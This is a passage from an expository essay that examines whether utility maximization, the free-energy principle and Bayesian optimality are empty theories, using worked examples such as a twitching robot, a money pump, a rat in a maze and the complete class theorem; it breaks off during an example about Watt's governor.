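# Is Any Behavior Optimal Under Some Model? Vacuity Objections to Free-Energy Minimization, Utility Maximization and Natural Selection

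## What does it mean to say a theory of behavior is empty?

Several theories explain behavior by treating it as the best way of achieving something. Expected utility theory treats an agent as maximizing the average value of the outcomes it brings about. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, any system that persists in a characteristic set of states can be described as minimizing a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Critics of both theories object that a theory explains nothing if it fits whatever happens. Biologists have faced a similar objection to "survival of the fittest" since the nineteenth century.

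The standard example is a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, which Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, used in an essay on whether intelligent machines must have goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, shows how easily such a robot can be called optimal. If a course of events scores 1 when the robot does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, no other behavior scores higher. The robot might also care about how the whole universe unfolds and prefer the unfolding that contains these particular twitches, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, so that twitching is as good as anything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior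 and 0 to any others, so even a rock counts as optimal.

### Optimal relative to what?

A policy is a rule for what a system would do after every possible history, where a history is the full sequence of what the system has observed and done. Someone watching the robot sees only a single run of its policy, such as one morning of twitching on one floor. The robot might do something else on gravel or after a kick.

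A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. To maximize expected utility, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines it, is to attach a value to each outcome and a probability to each outcome given each available action, and then always to take the action with the highest average. Suppose the robot has wheels, and there is a charger across the room and an open staircase on the way. Twitching on the spot is worth 0, reaching the charger is worth 10 and falling down the stairs is worth −50. The chance of a fall is one in ten. Rolling to the charger then has an expected utility of

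0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

which beats 0, so a robot that maximizes expected utility on these numbers rolls. Raise the chance of a fall to one in five and the total drops to −2, and now twitching is the better option. Doubling the cost of a fall instead has the same effect.

The probabilities come partly from a prior, which is the set of probabilities a system assigns to states of the world before the current evidence. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev define Bayesian updating as combining those prior probabilities with the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis. If a floor sensor that fires mostly near sudden drops fires, the chance of a fall goes up. How far it goes up depends on how high it was before and on how often the sensor gives false alarms.

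A generative model is a system's full assumed account of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) defines it as the joint probability of observations and their hidden causes, which is how likely each state of the world is to occur together with each sensor reading. It therefore includes a prior over the hidden states. Free energy also depends on the generative model, because it is an upper bound on how surprising an observation is under that model. The same observation may be very surprising under one model and unsurprising under another.

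Behavior is Bayes-optimal when it is best on average, given a stated prior, generative model and set of utilities. Without these three, together called a model here, "optimal" has no definite meaning. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) made this point in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replying to Bowers and Davis, who had accused Bayesian psychologists of telling "just so" stories. Bowers and Davis had distinguished the claim that people are optimal without qualification from the claim that they are optimal relative to some set of assumptions. Griffiths and colleagues answer that the unqualified claim is not well posed, and that the content of a Bayesian model lies in what it assumes about the problem people are solving. "The twitching robot is optimal" is incomplete until we specify a model, just as "the station is on the left" is incomplete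 until we know which way the speaker is facing. Whether the claim about the robot is empty then depends on how we chose the model.

### Four complaints

People who call these theories empty often mean more than one thing. The abstract of *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a preprint attacking the free-energy principle, accuses the principle of evading falsifiability, rebranding tautology as insight and interpreting all outcomes. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* combines two charges in the phrase "unfalsifiable tautology". It helps to separate these charges because a reply to one may not answer another.

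One complaint is that the theory is true by definition. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that if "fittest" means "reproduces most", then Darwin's survival of the fittest means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Friston partly accepts this description of his own principle. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call it "(almost) tautological" and say that as a mathematical statement it is not falsifiable. This may not be a serious problem, because being true by definition is a fault in a statement offered as a discovery about the world. Even *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* observes that any theorem with a computer-verified proof is also an unfalsifiable tautology, and nobody thinks worse of the theorem for it. Friston and colleagues compare their principle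 to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't help anyone learn to throw a ball but gives a physicist what is needed to simulate the path of a particular ball.

An explanation of behavior is circular when the only evidence for it is the behavior it is supposed to explain. Suppose someone says that a robot twitches because it values twitching, and the only evidence that it values twitching is that it twitches. The claim need not be true by definition, since an engineer might read the robot's code and find that it is false. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, a talk on what separates science from pseudo-science, tells a similar story about the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919 Popper described to him a child's case that did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately analyzed the case in terms of inferiority feelings and said he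 could be sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler interpreted each case in light of the earlier ones and then counted it as further confirmation.

A theory is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would conflict with it, and Popper took this to be what makes a theory unscientific. He imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behavior that either theory would fail to fit, which the theories' admirers saw as a strength.

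Popper contrasts Freud's and Adler's theories with Einstein's. General relativity implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, so that during an eclipse the stars around the sun would appear slightly out of place. Eddington's 1919 expedition checked for this shift, and its definite absence would have refuted the theory. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is," Popper concluded. He still said that much of Freud's and Adler's work was of considerable importance. Their claims were not true by definition, since a person might lack feelings of inferiority. But a theory that is not true by definition can still be unfalsifiable if its users allow themselves enough latitude in interpreting cases.

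The last complaint is underdetermination, which means that many models fit the data equally well. The robot near the stairs, which stays where it is and twitches, may have a model that gives a fall a chance of one in five. Or the chance may still be one in ten, but a fall counts as a loss of 100. Both models make twitching the best choice, and both are testable. If the battery runs down until reaching the charger is worth 12 instead of 10, a robot with the first model stays put, while a robot with the second sets off. A better experiment can resolve this sort of underdetermination. Xue and Rahnev describe the same situation in psychology, where a model that applies Bayes' rule and a model that merely compares the strength of a signal with a threshold can produce identical outputs. They suggest testing people under more varied conditions. For a task in which people judge the tilt of a striped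 patch, they propose crossing four priors, four reward structures and four levels of contrast, which makes 64 conditions and enough data to tell the models apart.

Some underdetermination is harder to resolve. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the afternoon, and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The two cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off eventually. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper on the free-energy principle, is more pessimistic. It says that whether a Bayes-optimal description suits a system's internal dynamics is "a question that cannot be answered", because internal states are private to the system by construction. The same passage mentions post-mortem studies and invasive procedures that do observe internal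 states, so the privacy looks like a feature of the formalism more than of brains. People can also open up a robot and inspect its internal states.

### Frameworks and models

Defenders of Bayesian psychology commonly accept the charge of unfalsifiability but deny that it is a problem. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions to account for a specific phenomenon, from a framework, which is a general perspective and a set of tools for making models. "Models are falsifiable, but frameworks are typically not," they write, adding that the same charge could be made against the germ theory of disease, quantum mechanics and evolution by natural selection. A framework proves useful when its models make new predictions that hold up, and it loses credibility when they need constant patching. Friston and colleagues argue similarly that the free-energy principle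 in general is not at risk of falsification, but that anyone who commits to a specific generative model has committed to a specific, falsifiable theory. For the robot, "it maximizes expected utility" is the framework. A model in which the charger is worth 10, a fall is worth −50 and the risk of falling is one in ten is falsified the first time the robot stays put and twitches.

*The math is not the territory* (2021) argues that both the praise and the criticism of the free-energy principle are largely mistaken. It draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's structure and its construal, roughly the mathematics and what scientists take the mathematics to be about. If that is right, falsifiability is the wrong test for the mathematics alone.

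The distinction between a framework and its specific models is sound, but it does less to answer the objection than its users sometimes suggest. If no result can count against the framework, a successful model supports it only to the extent that other frameworks would have had trouble producing that model. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers find the predictions of active inference, the theory of action built on the free-energy principle, too close to those of other theories to make it falsifiable in any useful sense. Pointing to a specific model does not answer them if the rival theories would have predicted the same thing. Researchers may also adjust a failing model instead of abandoning it. Griffiths and colleagues concede that suitable ad hoc adjustments can save any hypothesis, as Popper had before them, though he added that such adjustments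 destroy or at least lower the theory's scientific status.

Still, the narrower claim is sometimes testable and does poorly when tested. Xue and Rahnev think "cognition is Bayesian" is too broad to test, and propose testing whether the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule. When people report how confident they are in a perceptual judgment, the comparisons Xue and Rahnev cite favor models that do not use the rule. Two of the three comparisons come from their own studies, and they call the findings preliminary. They say that even if the narrower claim failed repeatedly, the broad Bayesian view would survive as an abstract characterization of cognition, though no longer as a description of how the mind works.

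### "Every" and "some"

The twitching robot illustrates the objection that every behavior is optimal under some model. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* comes close to saying this. It describes the complete class theorem, a result in statistics, as showing that for any pair of behaviors and preferences, some priors make the behavior Bayes-optimal. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* makes a more careful claim, which is that if a decision rule is admissible, we can find a prior and a cost function that make it Bayes-optimal. A decision rule is admissible when no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some, so this claim doesn't cover rules that another rule beats in some states and matches in the rest.

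The claim that every behavior is optimal under some model does not imply the far stronger claim that there is one model under which every behavior is optimal. For utility functions, though, such a model exists. Grace's indifferent robot values every outcome equally, so twitching, rolling to the charger and falling down the stairs are all optimal for it. A theory consisting of only this model would be empty no matter when somebody adopted it. The usual way to exclude the model is to require that the behavior beat the alternatives, not just tie with them.

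Each of the other utility functions in the robot story fits only some behaviors. The function that scores 1 for whatever the twitching robot does in each situation, and 0 for everything else, makes rolling to the charger a mistake. Someone who writes that function down on Monday has made a prediction, which is wrong if the robot sets off across the room on Tuesday. So the fact that every behavior fits some model makes the theory empty only if the theorist may choose the model after seeing the behavior. In that case "optimal under some model" is compatible with anything the robot could do, which is what it means for a theory to be vacuous. If the theorist must name one of these functions first, or pick from a short list of them drawn up beforehand, some behavior will not fit.

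Naming the model first is difficult, though, because the function that scores 1 for whatever the robot does depends on the robot's whole policy, and on Monday the theorist has seen only one run. A function that rewards twitching forever gives that run a perfect score, and so does one that rewards twitching until noon on Tuesday and rolling to the charger after that. Monday's data fit both equally well, so any prediction for Tuesday depends on a further assumption, such as that the robot's preferences do not change overnight.

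Grace argues instead that the objection considers only what is logically possible, when what matters is how probable each behavior is. Any sequence of actions is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but this shows only that the theory never reduces a sequence's probability to zero, "which is hardly saying anything". A theorist could spread probability over many models before observing any behavior and still expect some behaviors much more than others. Twitching forever would then be possible but very surprising. Those probabilities would have to come from something other than the behavior in question, and for the robot on the floor it is not obvious what that would be.

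## Why can any behavior be described as maximizing utility?

The function that makes the twitching robot optimal can be constructed for any policy, as Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Suppose a system's policy specifies what it does after every possible history. Let U(h, a), the value of taking action a after history h, be 1 if the policy takes a after h and 0 otherwise. The system then gets 1 at every step. No policy can get more, so the system's own policy is optimal.

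We can also score complete histories, giving 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the system would have taken at that point, and 0 to the rest. Suppose a robot acts twice. Before each action, its sensor registers either stillness or a kick, and the robot then twitches or rolls. Its policy is to twitch after stillness and roll after a kick. With two readings and two actions at each step, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete histories. For each of the four sequences of readings, only one sequence of actions matches the policy, so four histories score 1 and the other twelve score 0.

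Under this function, a policy's expected utility is the probability that it produces a matching history. The robot's own policy always produces a match, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible value. This is true however likely kicks are, and however likely the robot believes them to be. The construction therefore works even if the robot's beliefs are fixed in advance, as long as the utility function can be chosen freely.

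Shah adds that any other policy gets less than this, which is true only if every reading has some chance of occurring. Suppose a kick comes with probability 1/4 at each step, independently. A robot that always twitches produces a matching history only if no kick comes, which has probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so it does worse. But if nobody ever kicks the robot, always twitching also scores 1, even though the two policies would act differently at the first kick.

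A constant utility function, like that of the robot that is indifferent between all outcomes, makes every policy optimal, including policies that act at random. The history-matching function favors particular behavior, but it only restates the policy.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem deriving utility maximization from axioms is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Shah raises the worry that it seems odd for economists and philosophers to prize this theorem if every system maximizes some utility function. But the theorem starts from preferences, and an agent has many preferences that its behavior never reveals.

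*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines a lottery as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences between lotteries must satisfy four axioms. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when the probabilities change slightly. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. For example, a robot that prefers reaching its charger to twitching must also prefer a coin flip between the charger and a fall down the stairs to a coin flip between twitching and the fall.

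If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where each sum runs over all outcomes ω. The two sides are the expected utilities of L and M. The function is unique except that we may replace u with au + b for any positive a.

The utilities are derived from the robot's preferences. Suppose the robot prefers the charger to twitching and twitching to a fall. By continuity, there is some risk of falling at which the robot is indifferent between rolling to the charger and twitching. Say that risk is one in six. If we give the charger a utility of 1 and the fall a utility of 0, twitching must have a utility of 5/6, because that is the average utility of the gamble. Multiplying these utilities by 60 and subtracting 50 gives the ones we used for the robot near the stairs,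 which were 10 for the charger, −50 for a fall and 0 for twitching, so both sets represent the same preferences.

For this reason, the philosopher James Dreier argues in *Rational preference* (1996) that it is misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility. The advice can't help an agent that violates the axioms, because it has no utility function to maximize, or one that satisfies them, because it already maximizes one. He thinks the norms worth discussing are the axioms themselves.

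The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. Outcomes can be snapshots of the world, such as "the robot is at the charger", or complete histories, and Levine mentions whole trajectories as one possible choice. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and as Shah points out, in a world without chance they require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes be transitive. If outcomes are histories, transitivity rules out no observable behavior. An observer can rank the one history the system brings about above all the others, and on this basis AI Impacts can call any observed behavior coherent. No preference cycle can be observed, because each history includes its own date and everything before it, so the system never faces a choice involving the same history twice.

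### The money pump

The standard argument for transitive preferences is that an agent without them will lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a trader holds good A and will pay a cent to swap it for B, a cent to swap B for C, and a cent to swap C for A. After three trades the trader has A again and is three cents poorer. Starting with a dollar, the trader can repeat this cycle 33 times and finish with A and one cent.

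No utility function over the goods fits this behavior, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together imply u(A) > u(A). Counting money as part of the outcome removes the contradiction. The trades then imply only that the trader prefers A and 97 cents to A and a dollar, which is consistent for somebody who wants less money. The money-pump argument therefore also assumes that the trader prefers more money to less.

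Even with this assumption, the trader has a consistent utility function if the outcomes include the time. Suppose that one swap is available each day, B for A on the first day, C for B on the second and A for C on the third, and that holding a good is worth the following number of cents:

| Good held | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |

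A trader who makes all three swaps gains 9 cents of value and pays 3, for a net gain of 6 cents. Holding A throughout yields 3 cents, stopping after one swap yields 2, and stopping after two yields 4. Going around the cycle is therefore the best policy, and if the pattern repeats every three days, the trader will go around again.

Some people do have preferences like these. Ferris wheel passengers pay to end up where they got on, and this is coherent because they want the ride. We can also test whether the table describes the trader. Suppose that on the first day we give the trader B and offer to swap it for C. A trader who simply prefers C to B will pay the cent. A trader with the values in the table will refuse, because B is worth 3 that day and C is worth nothing. But if the trader pays, someone defending the claim that the trader maximizes utility can always replace the table with a function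 over whole histories that rewards this swap too.

Whether the trader's losses are a mistake depends on the standard we use. By the values in the table, the trader is doing well. Levine appeals to selection instead, since agents who pay to trade around a cycle end up poorer and competition may drive them out over time. That standard does not depend on what the trader wants, so redescribing the trader's preferences cannot help the trader meet it.

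### Which differences between outcomes count?

Philosophers call the move from "holding B" to "holding B on the first day" fine individuation, because it divides one outcome into several. There are good reasons to allow it in some cases. John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but the cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. The two do seem different, since only the first involves cowardice.

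Dreier worries that the same move works for everyone and so makes the axioms trivial. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third. The Y she rejected and the Y she chose were on offer at different times and against different alternatives, so we can always treat them as different outcomes. Her three choices then involve six outcomes, X-rather-than-Y, Y-rather-than-X and so on. Each outcome appears in only one choice, so the choices can't form a cycle. Dreier concludes that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through their choices.

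The axioms still apply to her preferences, because completeness requires her to rank all six outcomes against each other, including Y-rather-than-X against Y-rather-than-Z. But nobody can offer her that choice, because the first outcome requires the alternative to have been X and the second requires it to have been Z. Dreier calls preferences like this one impractical, and reserves "practical" for preferences between things a person could actually choose between.

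His own remedy is to ask her whether it mattered to her what else was on offer. If she says it didn't, then she is indifferent between the two versions of X, of Y and of Z. Together with her three choices, these indifferences bring back the cycle, and we can conclude that her preferences are intransitive after all. If she says the alternatives did matter, as they did to Maurice, we can't conclude this. She might be mistaken about herself, though, or invent a distinction to avoid seeming inconsistent.

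Broome instead argues that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. Cowardice passes this test, but the date on which the trader holds good B usually doesn't. The date might matter if B were an umbrella and rain were due on the first day. The requirement gives the axioms content, but only by bringing in a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. That is a serious problem for anyone who holds, as many decision theorists do, that no single preference is irrational and only combinations of preferences can be. Philosophers call this view moderate Humeanism, and Broome thinks the problem of individuating outcomes undermines it.

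*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends moderate Humeanism against him. According to the article, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. That would require a separate theory of representation, which mostly remains to be written. Separating the two theories seems right, but it concedes the critic's main point, since the axioms then exclude nothing until someone supplies the description.

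Besides the agent's behavior, Dreier relies on the agent's testimony and Broome relies on a standard of reasonableness. Neither approach helps much with a robot that can't answer questions and has no obvious standard of reasonableness to meet, though an engineer might be able to tell from its code which differences it registers.

### The charge in economics

Grace notes that others had observed before Shah that any behavior fits some utility function, and economists had been arguing about it for decades. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that one can define a person's interests so that whatever he chooses furthers them. Sen traced the dispute back to Joseph Butler, who preached against the idea in the eighteenth century.

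Lawrence Boland, in *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981), argued that critics were wrong to call the hypothesis a tautology. He took it to mean that every decision maker maximizes something. Nobody can verify this, because there are too many decision makers to check, and nobody can refute it, because failing to find what someone maximizes doesn't show that they maximize nothing. Boland denied that this made it a tautology, since it could still be false. But it can be false only if there is some limit on what may count as the thing maximized. Without one, the history-matching function gives everybody something to maximize, and the hypothesis is a theorem. Tests on consumer choices impose such a limit by counting only bundles of goods as outcomes.

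### Goals and beliefs together

These constructions vary only the utility function. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also varies the system's beliefs. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. The paper models a system that produces an output and receives an input at each step. There are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and the outputs can be random. The paper assumes that the theorist knows the system's whole policy.

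To interpret the system, the theorist imagines an environment that sends it inputs and in which an event called success may occur at any step. The system gets no signal that it has succeeded. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and need not resemble its real environment. Success represents the system's goal. McGregor and colleagues count an interpretation as permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

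Every system has a permissible interpretation of this kind. In what they call the doom environment, success never occurs, so all policies tie for best, just as under a constant utility function. It is harder to find an environment in which a given policy beats every other. Their main theorem is that one exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random.

Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs the environment. At every step it sends a random input and produces a success with probability 3/4. If the system ever does something that the chosen policy would not do, the environment turns into the doom environment, where success is impossible. A system that follows the policy succeeds eventually with probability 1, because the chance of missing n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Any other system has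 some chance of departing from the policy before its first success, so its probability of success is less than 1. For example, in the environment built for a robot that always twitches, a robot that always rolls succeeds with probability exactly 3/4, because it can succeed only on the first step, before its mistake takes effect.

The details rule out the kind of tie the twitching robot got when nobody kicked it. Because the inputs are random, every situation has some chance of arising, so what the system does in each of them counts. The figure 3/4 is arbitrary, but it can't be 0 or 1. If success were certain on the first step, the system could behave in any way afterward and do just as well.

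A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. Suppose a robot flips a fair coin once to decide whether to twitch forever or roll forever. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for twitching and rolling. If twitching succeeds 60 percent of the time and rolling 40 percent, the robot succeeds 50 percent of the time and would do better to always twitch. If twitching and rolling succeed equally often, flipping the coin does no better than either.

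McGregor and colleagues show that a silly interpretation of a system need not break down as the system receives new information. If a policy is optimal for some imagined environment today, then after any possible sequence of inputs and outputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule and takes into account the system's inputs and outputs. Oddly, it also assumes that success has not yet happened, because nothing the system does matters after success. So the fact that we can describe a system as updating its beliefs in an orderly way doesn't distinguish it from other systems.

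McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to pick out agents by their behavior alone, because optimal systems don't behave in any special way apart from being deterministic. They also acknowledge that the theorem does little to identify what a system wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique up to rescaling, but many environments, which may be very different, can single out the same policy. McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength, since they think that taking the intentional stance involves choosing how to apply it.

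Explaining a system with the testing environment amounts to attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail forever, and they suspect that explaining a real agent this way will "rarely if ever be fruitful". Their framework determines which interpretations are consistent with a policy but gives no way to rank them, and it leaves out Dennett's point that treating a system as an agent is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer is bounded rationality, which compares a policy only with others that have the same limits on memory or computation.

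Restricting the comparison does change which policies an environment can single out. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver needs to take the second exit but can't remember how many have gone by. Always continuing fails, and so does always turning off, because the driver then leaves at the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of taking the second is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. So a driver who flips a fair coin at every exit succeeds one time in four, and no other driver without memory does as well.

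## Can any behavior be described as minimizing free energy?

A utility function is easy to fit to any behavior partly because its values can be any numbers. The free-energy account represents a system's goals, as well as its beliefs, as probability distributions. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a theorist might seem to have less room to fit whatever happens.

A rat is at the fork of a maze, with food on the left or on the right, and it can't see which. One of two lamps then lights up, and it is on the same side as the food 80 percent of the time. The rat's prior gives each side a probability of one half.

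### Variational free energy

Write z for the hidden state (where the food is), x for the observation (which lamp is lit), p(x, z) for the generative model and q(z) for the belief that the rat adopts. Variational free energy, which Levine defines in almost the same notation, is

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) [log q(z) − log p(x, z)],

where the sum runs over the hidden states and the logarithms are natural ones. Rearranging gives

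F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) − log p(x).

The term −log p(x) is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation has low probability under the model. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined for two distributions r and s as the sum of r log(r/s). Here it measures how far the rat's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

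Suppose the left lamp lights up. Under the model, the joint probability of this and food on the left is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the joint probability of this and food on the right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The total probability is 0.5, so the surprise is −log 0.5 = 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the rat should now assign food on the left a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If it does, its free energy is 0.693, equal to the surprise. If it ignores the lamp and keeps that probability at 0.5, its free energy is 0.916.

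Bayes' rule requires p(x), which is a sum over every hidden state. The rat has only two states to add up, but a realistic model may have far too many. Minimizing free energy is useful because the first formula avoids this sum. If the system can represent only simple beliefs, minimizing F gives the simple belief closest to the correct one.

Whether a rat is minimizing free energy depends on the model we use. A rat that keeps its belief at one half after seeing the lamp isn't minimizing free energy under the model above, but it is under a model in which the lamps light up at random.

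### Goals as probabilities

To choose actions, active inference uses a different quantity, expected free energy. Levine gives the score of a policy π, for each time step, as

G(π) = E[−log g(x)] − I(z; x),

and the system prefers policies with low scores. Here g is the preference distribution, so the first term is the average surprise of the observations the policy will bring, measured against what the system seeks. Levine's example is a creature that gives nearly all its preference to a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The second term is the information gain, which is how much the system expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. For the rat, looking at the lamps moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.8 in one direction or the other, for a gain of 0.193.

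Suppose the rat's preference distribution g gives 0.9 to seeing the left arm of the maze and 0.1 to seeing the right. The surprises are −log 0.9 = 0.105 and −log 0.1 = 2.303. If we define utility as u(x) = log g(x), the left arm has utility −0.105 and the right arm −2.303, so minimizing the first term of G is the same as maximizing expected utility.

The translation also works in reverse. For the robot near the stairs, the charger was worth 10, twitching 0 and a fall −50. Raising e to each of these and dividing by the total gives a preference of about 0.99995 for the charger, 0.00005 for twitching and less than 10⁻²⁵ for a fall. The logarithms of these preferences differ by exactly 10 and 50, as the utilities did. Requiring the preferences to add up to 1 doesn't restrict the theorist's choice of utilities, because dividing by the total only shifts every utility by the same amount.

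Levine's formula covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time, whereas the function that makes the twitching robot optimal scores its actions after each history. But we can let the robot's sensors register its own movements and define its preferences over whole sequences of observations. Twitching is then optimal again if the preference distribution gives nearly all its weight to sequences in which the robot twitches as it actually does. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, more directly replace the policy with prior beliefs about how the agent will move from state to state, and show that any optimal policy can be specified this way.

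### The complete class theorem

Proponents of active inference often support their claims about optimality with the complete class theorem, which they credit to the statisticians Abraham Wald (1947) and Lawrence Brown (1981). It concerns decision rules, which say what to do after each possible observation. The rat has four of them, apart from mixtures, with these chances of finding the food:

| Rule | Food on the left | Food on the right |
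|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Go against the lamp | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the simplest version of the theorem, there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between rules at random. Every admissible rule is then Bayes-optimal for some prior over the states. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions and shows only that every admissible rule is either Bayes-optimal or a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. For example, when estimating the average of a bell curve from a single measurement, reporting that measurement is an admissible rule. No prior makes it exactly optimal, but the optimal rules for wider and wider priors get as close to it as we like.

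The proof for finitely many states is geometric. With two states, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its chances of success in each state. Mixtures of rules fill the region between the points, and the admissible rules lie along its upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the line's slope gives the prior.

If the rat's prior for the left is p, always going left succeeds with probability p and following the lamp succeeds with probability 0.8. Always going left is therefore optimal whenever p is at least 0.8. An observer who sees the rat always go left can't tell whether its prior is 0.8 or 0.99.

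Going against the lamp succeeds 20 percent of the time wherever the food is, while following the lamp succeeds 80 percent of the time, so no prior makes going against it optimal. The rule isn't admissible, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. To make it optimal, we have to change something that the theorem holds fixed. We could change the payoff by saying that the rat wants to avoid the food, or change the rat's beliefs about the lamp by saying that it thinks the lamp is on the same side as the food only 20 percent of the time.

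### Stronger versions of the theorem

*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* states the theorem for admissible rules. Others leave out this condition. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes the theorem to suggest that every behavior, even a pathological one, is Bayes-optimal under some prior. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* makes a similar claim about any pair of behaviors and preferences. If the prior is only about where the food is, the rat that goes against the lamp is a counterexample to both claims.

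The stronger version can be rescued if the hidden state includes whether somebody has wired the lamps backwards, in which case they light up on the wrong side 80 percent of the time. Going against the lamp then does better than following it in some states, so it is admissible, and the theorem supplies a prior under which it is optimal. If the rat thinks the lamps are 90 percent likely to be reversed and the food is equally likely to be on either side, going against the lamp succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and following it with probability 0.26.

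So whether some prior can justify the rat's behavior depends on how many possibilities we count as states. Dreier similarly worries that we can make any choices look transitive by splitting outcomes finely enough. Adding states is sometimes legitimate, since rats may well be uncertain about lamps. But a theorist who can add states after seeing the behavior can always add one in which the behavior would have worked.

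The difference matters in psychiatry, where researchers use these models to explain unusual behavior. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* suggests that a pathological behavior makes sense once we know the prior behind it. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review, is more cautious. Under the heading "The embarrassment of Bayesian riches", it says that any behavior can be explained as optimal inference given some set of priors and some utility function. This claim covers the rat because it lets the payoffs vary as well as the beliefs. The review adds that some behavior undoubtedly comes from inference that has broken down, and that drug-induced psychosis and dementia are likely examples. If both statements are right, finding priors that explain a patient's behavior doesn't tell us whether the patient's inference is intact.

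### Governors and learning algorithms

The free-energy account also applies to things we don't normally think of as having beliefs. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) gives an active inference account of James Watt's governor, a device that kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

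Such an account can work because, under simplifying assumptions, minimizing free energy amounts to minimizing weighted prediction error. Suppose we assign the governor a model in which speed is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 revolutions per minute and a standard deviation of 5. The surprise at a speed of 110 then exceeds the surprise at 100 by 10²/(2 × 5²) = 2. When the valve closes and the speed drops to 105, the excess falls to 0.5.

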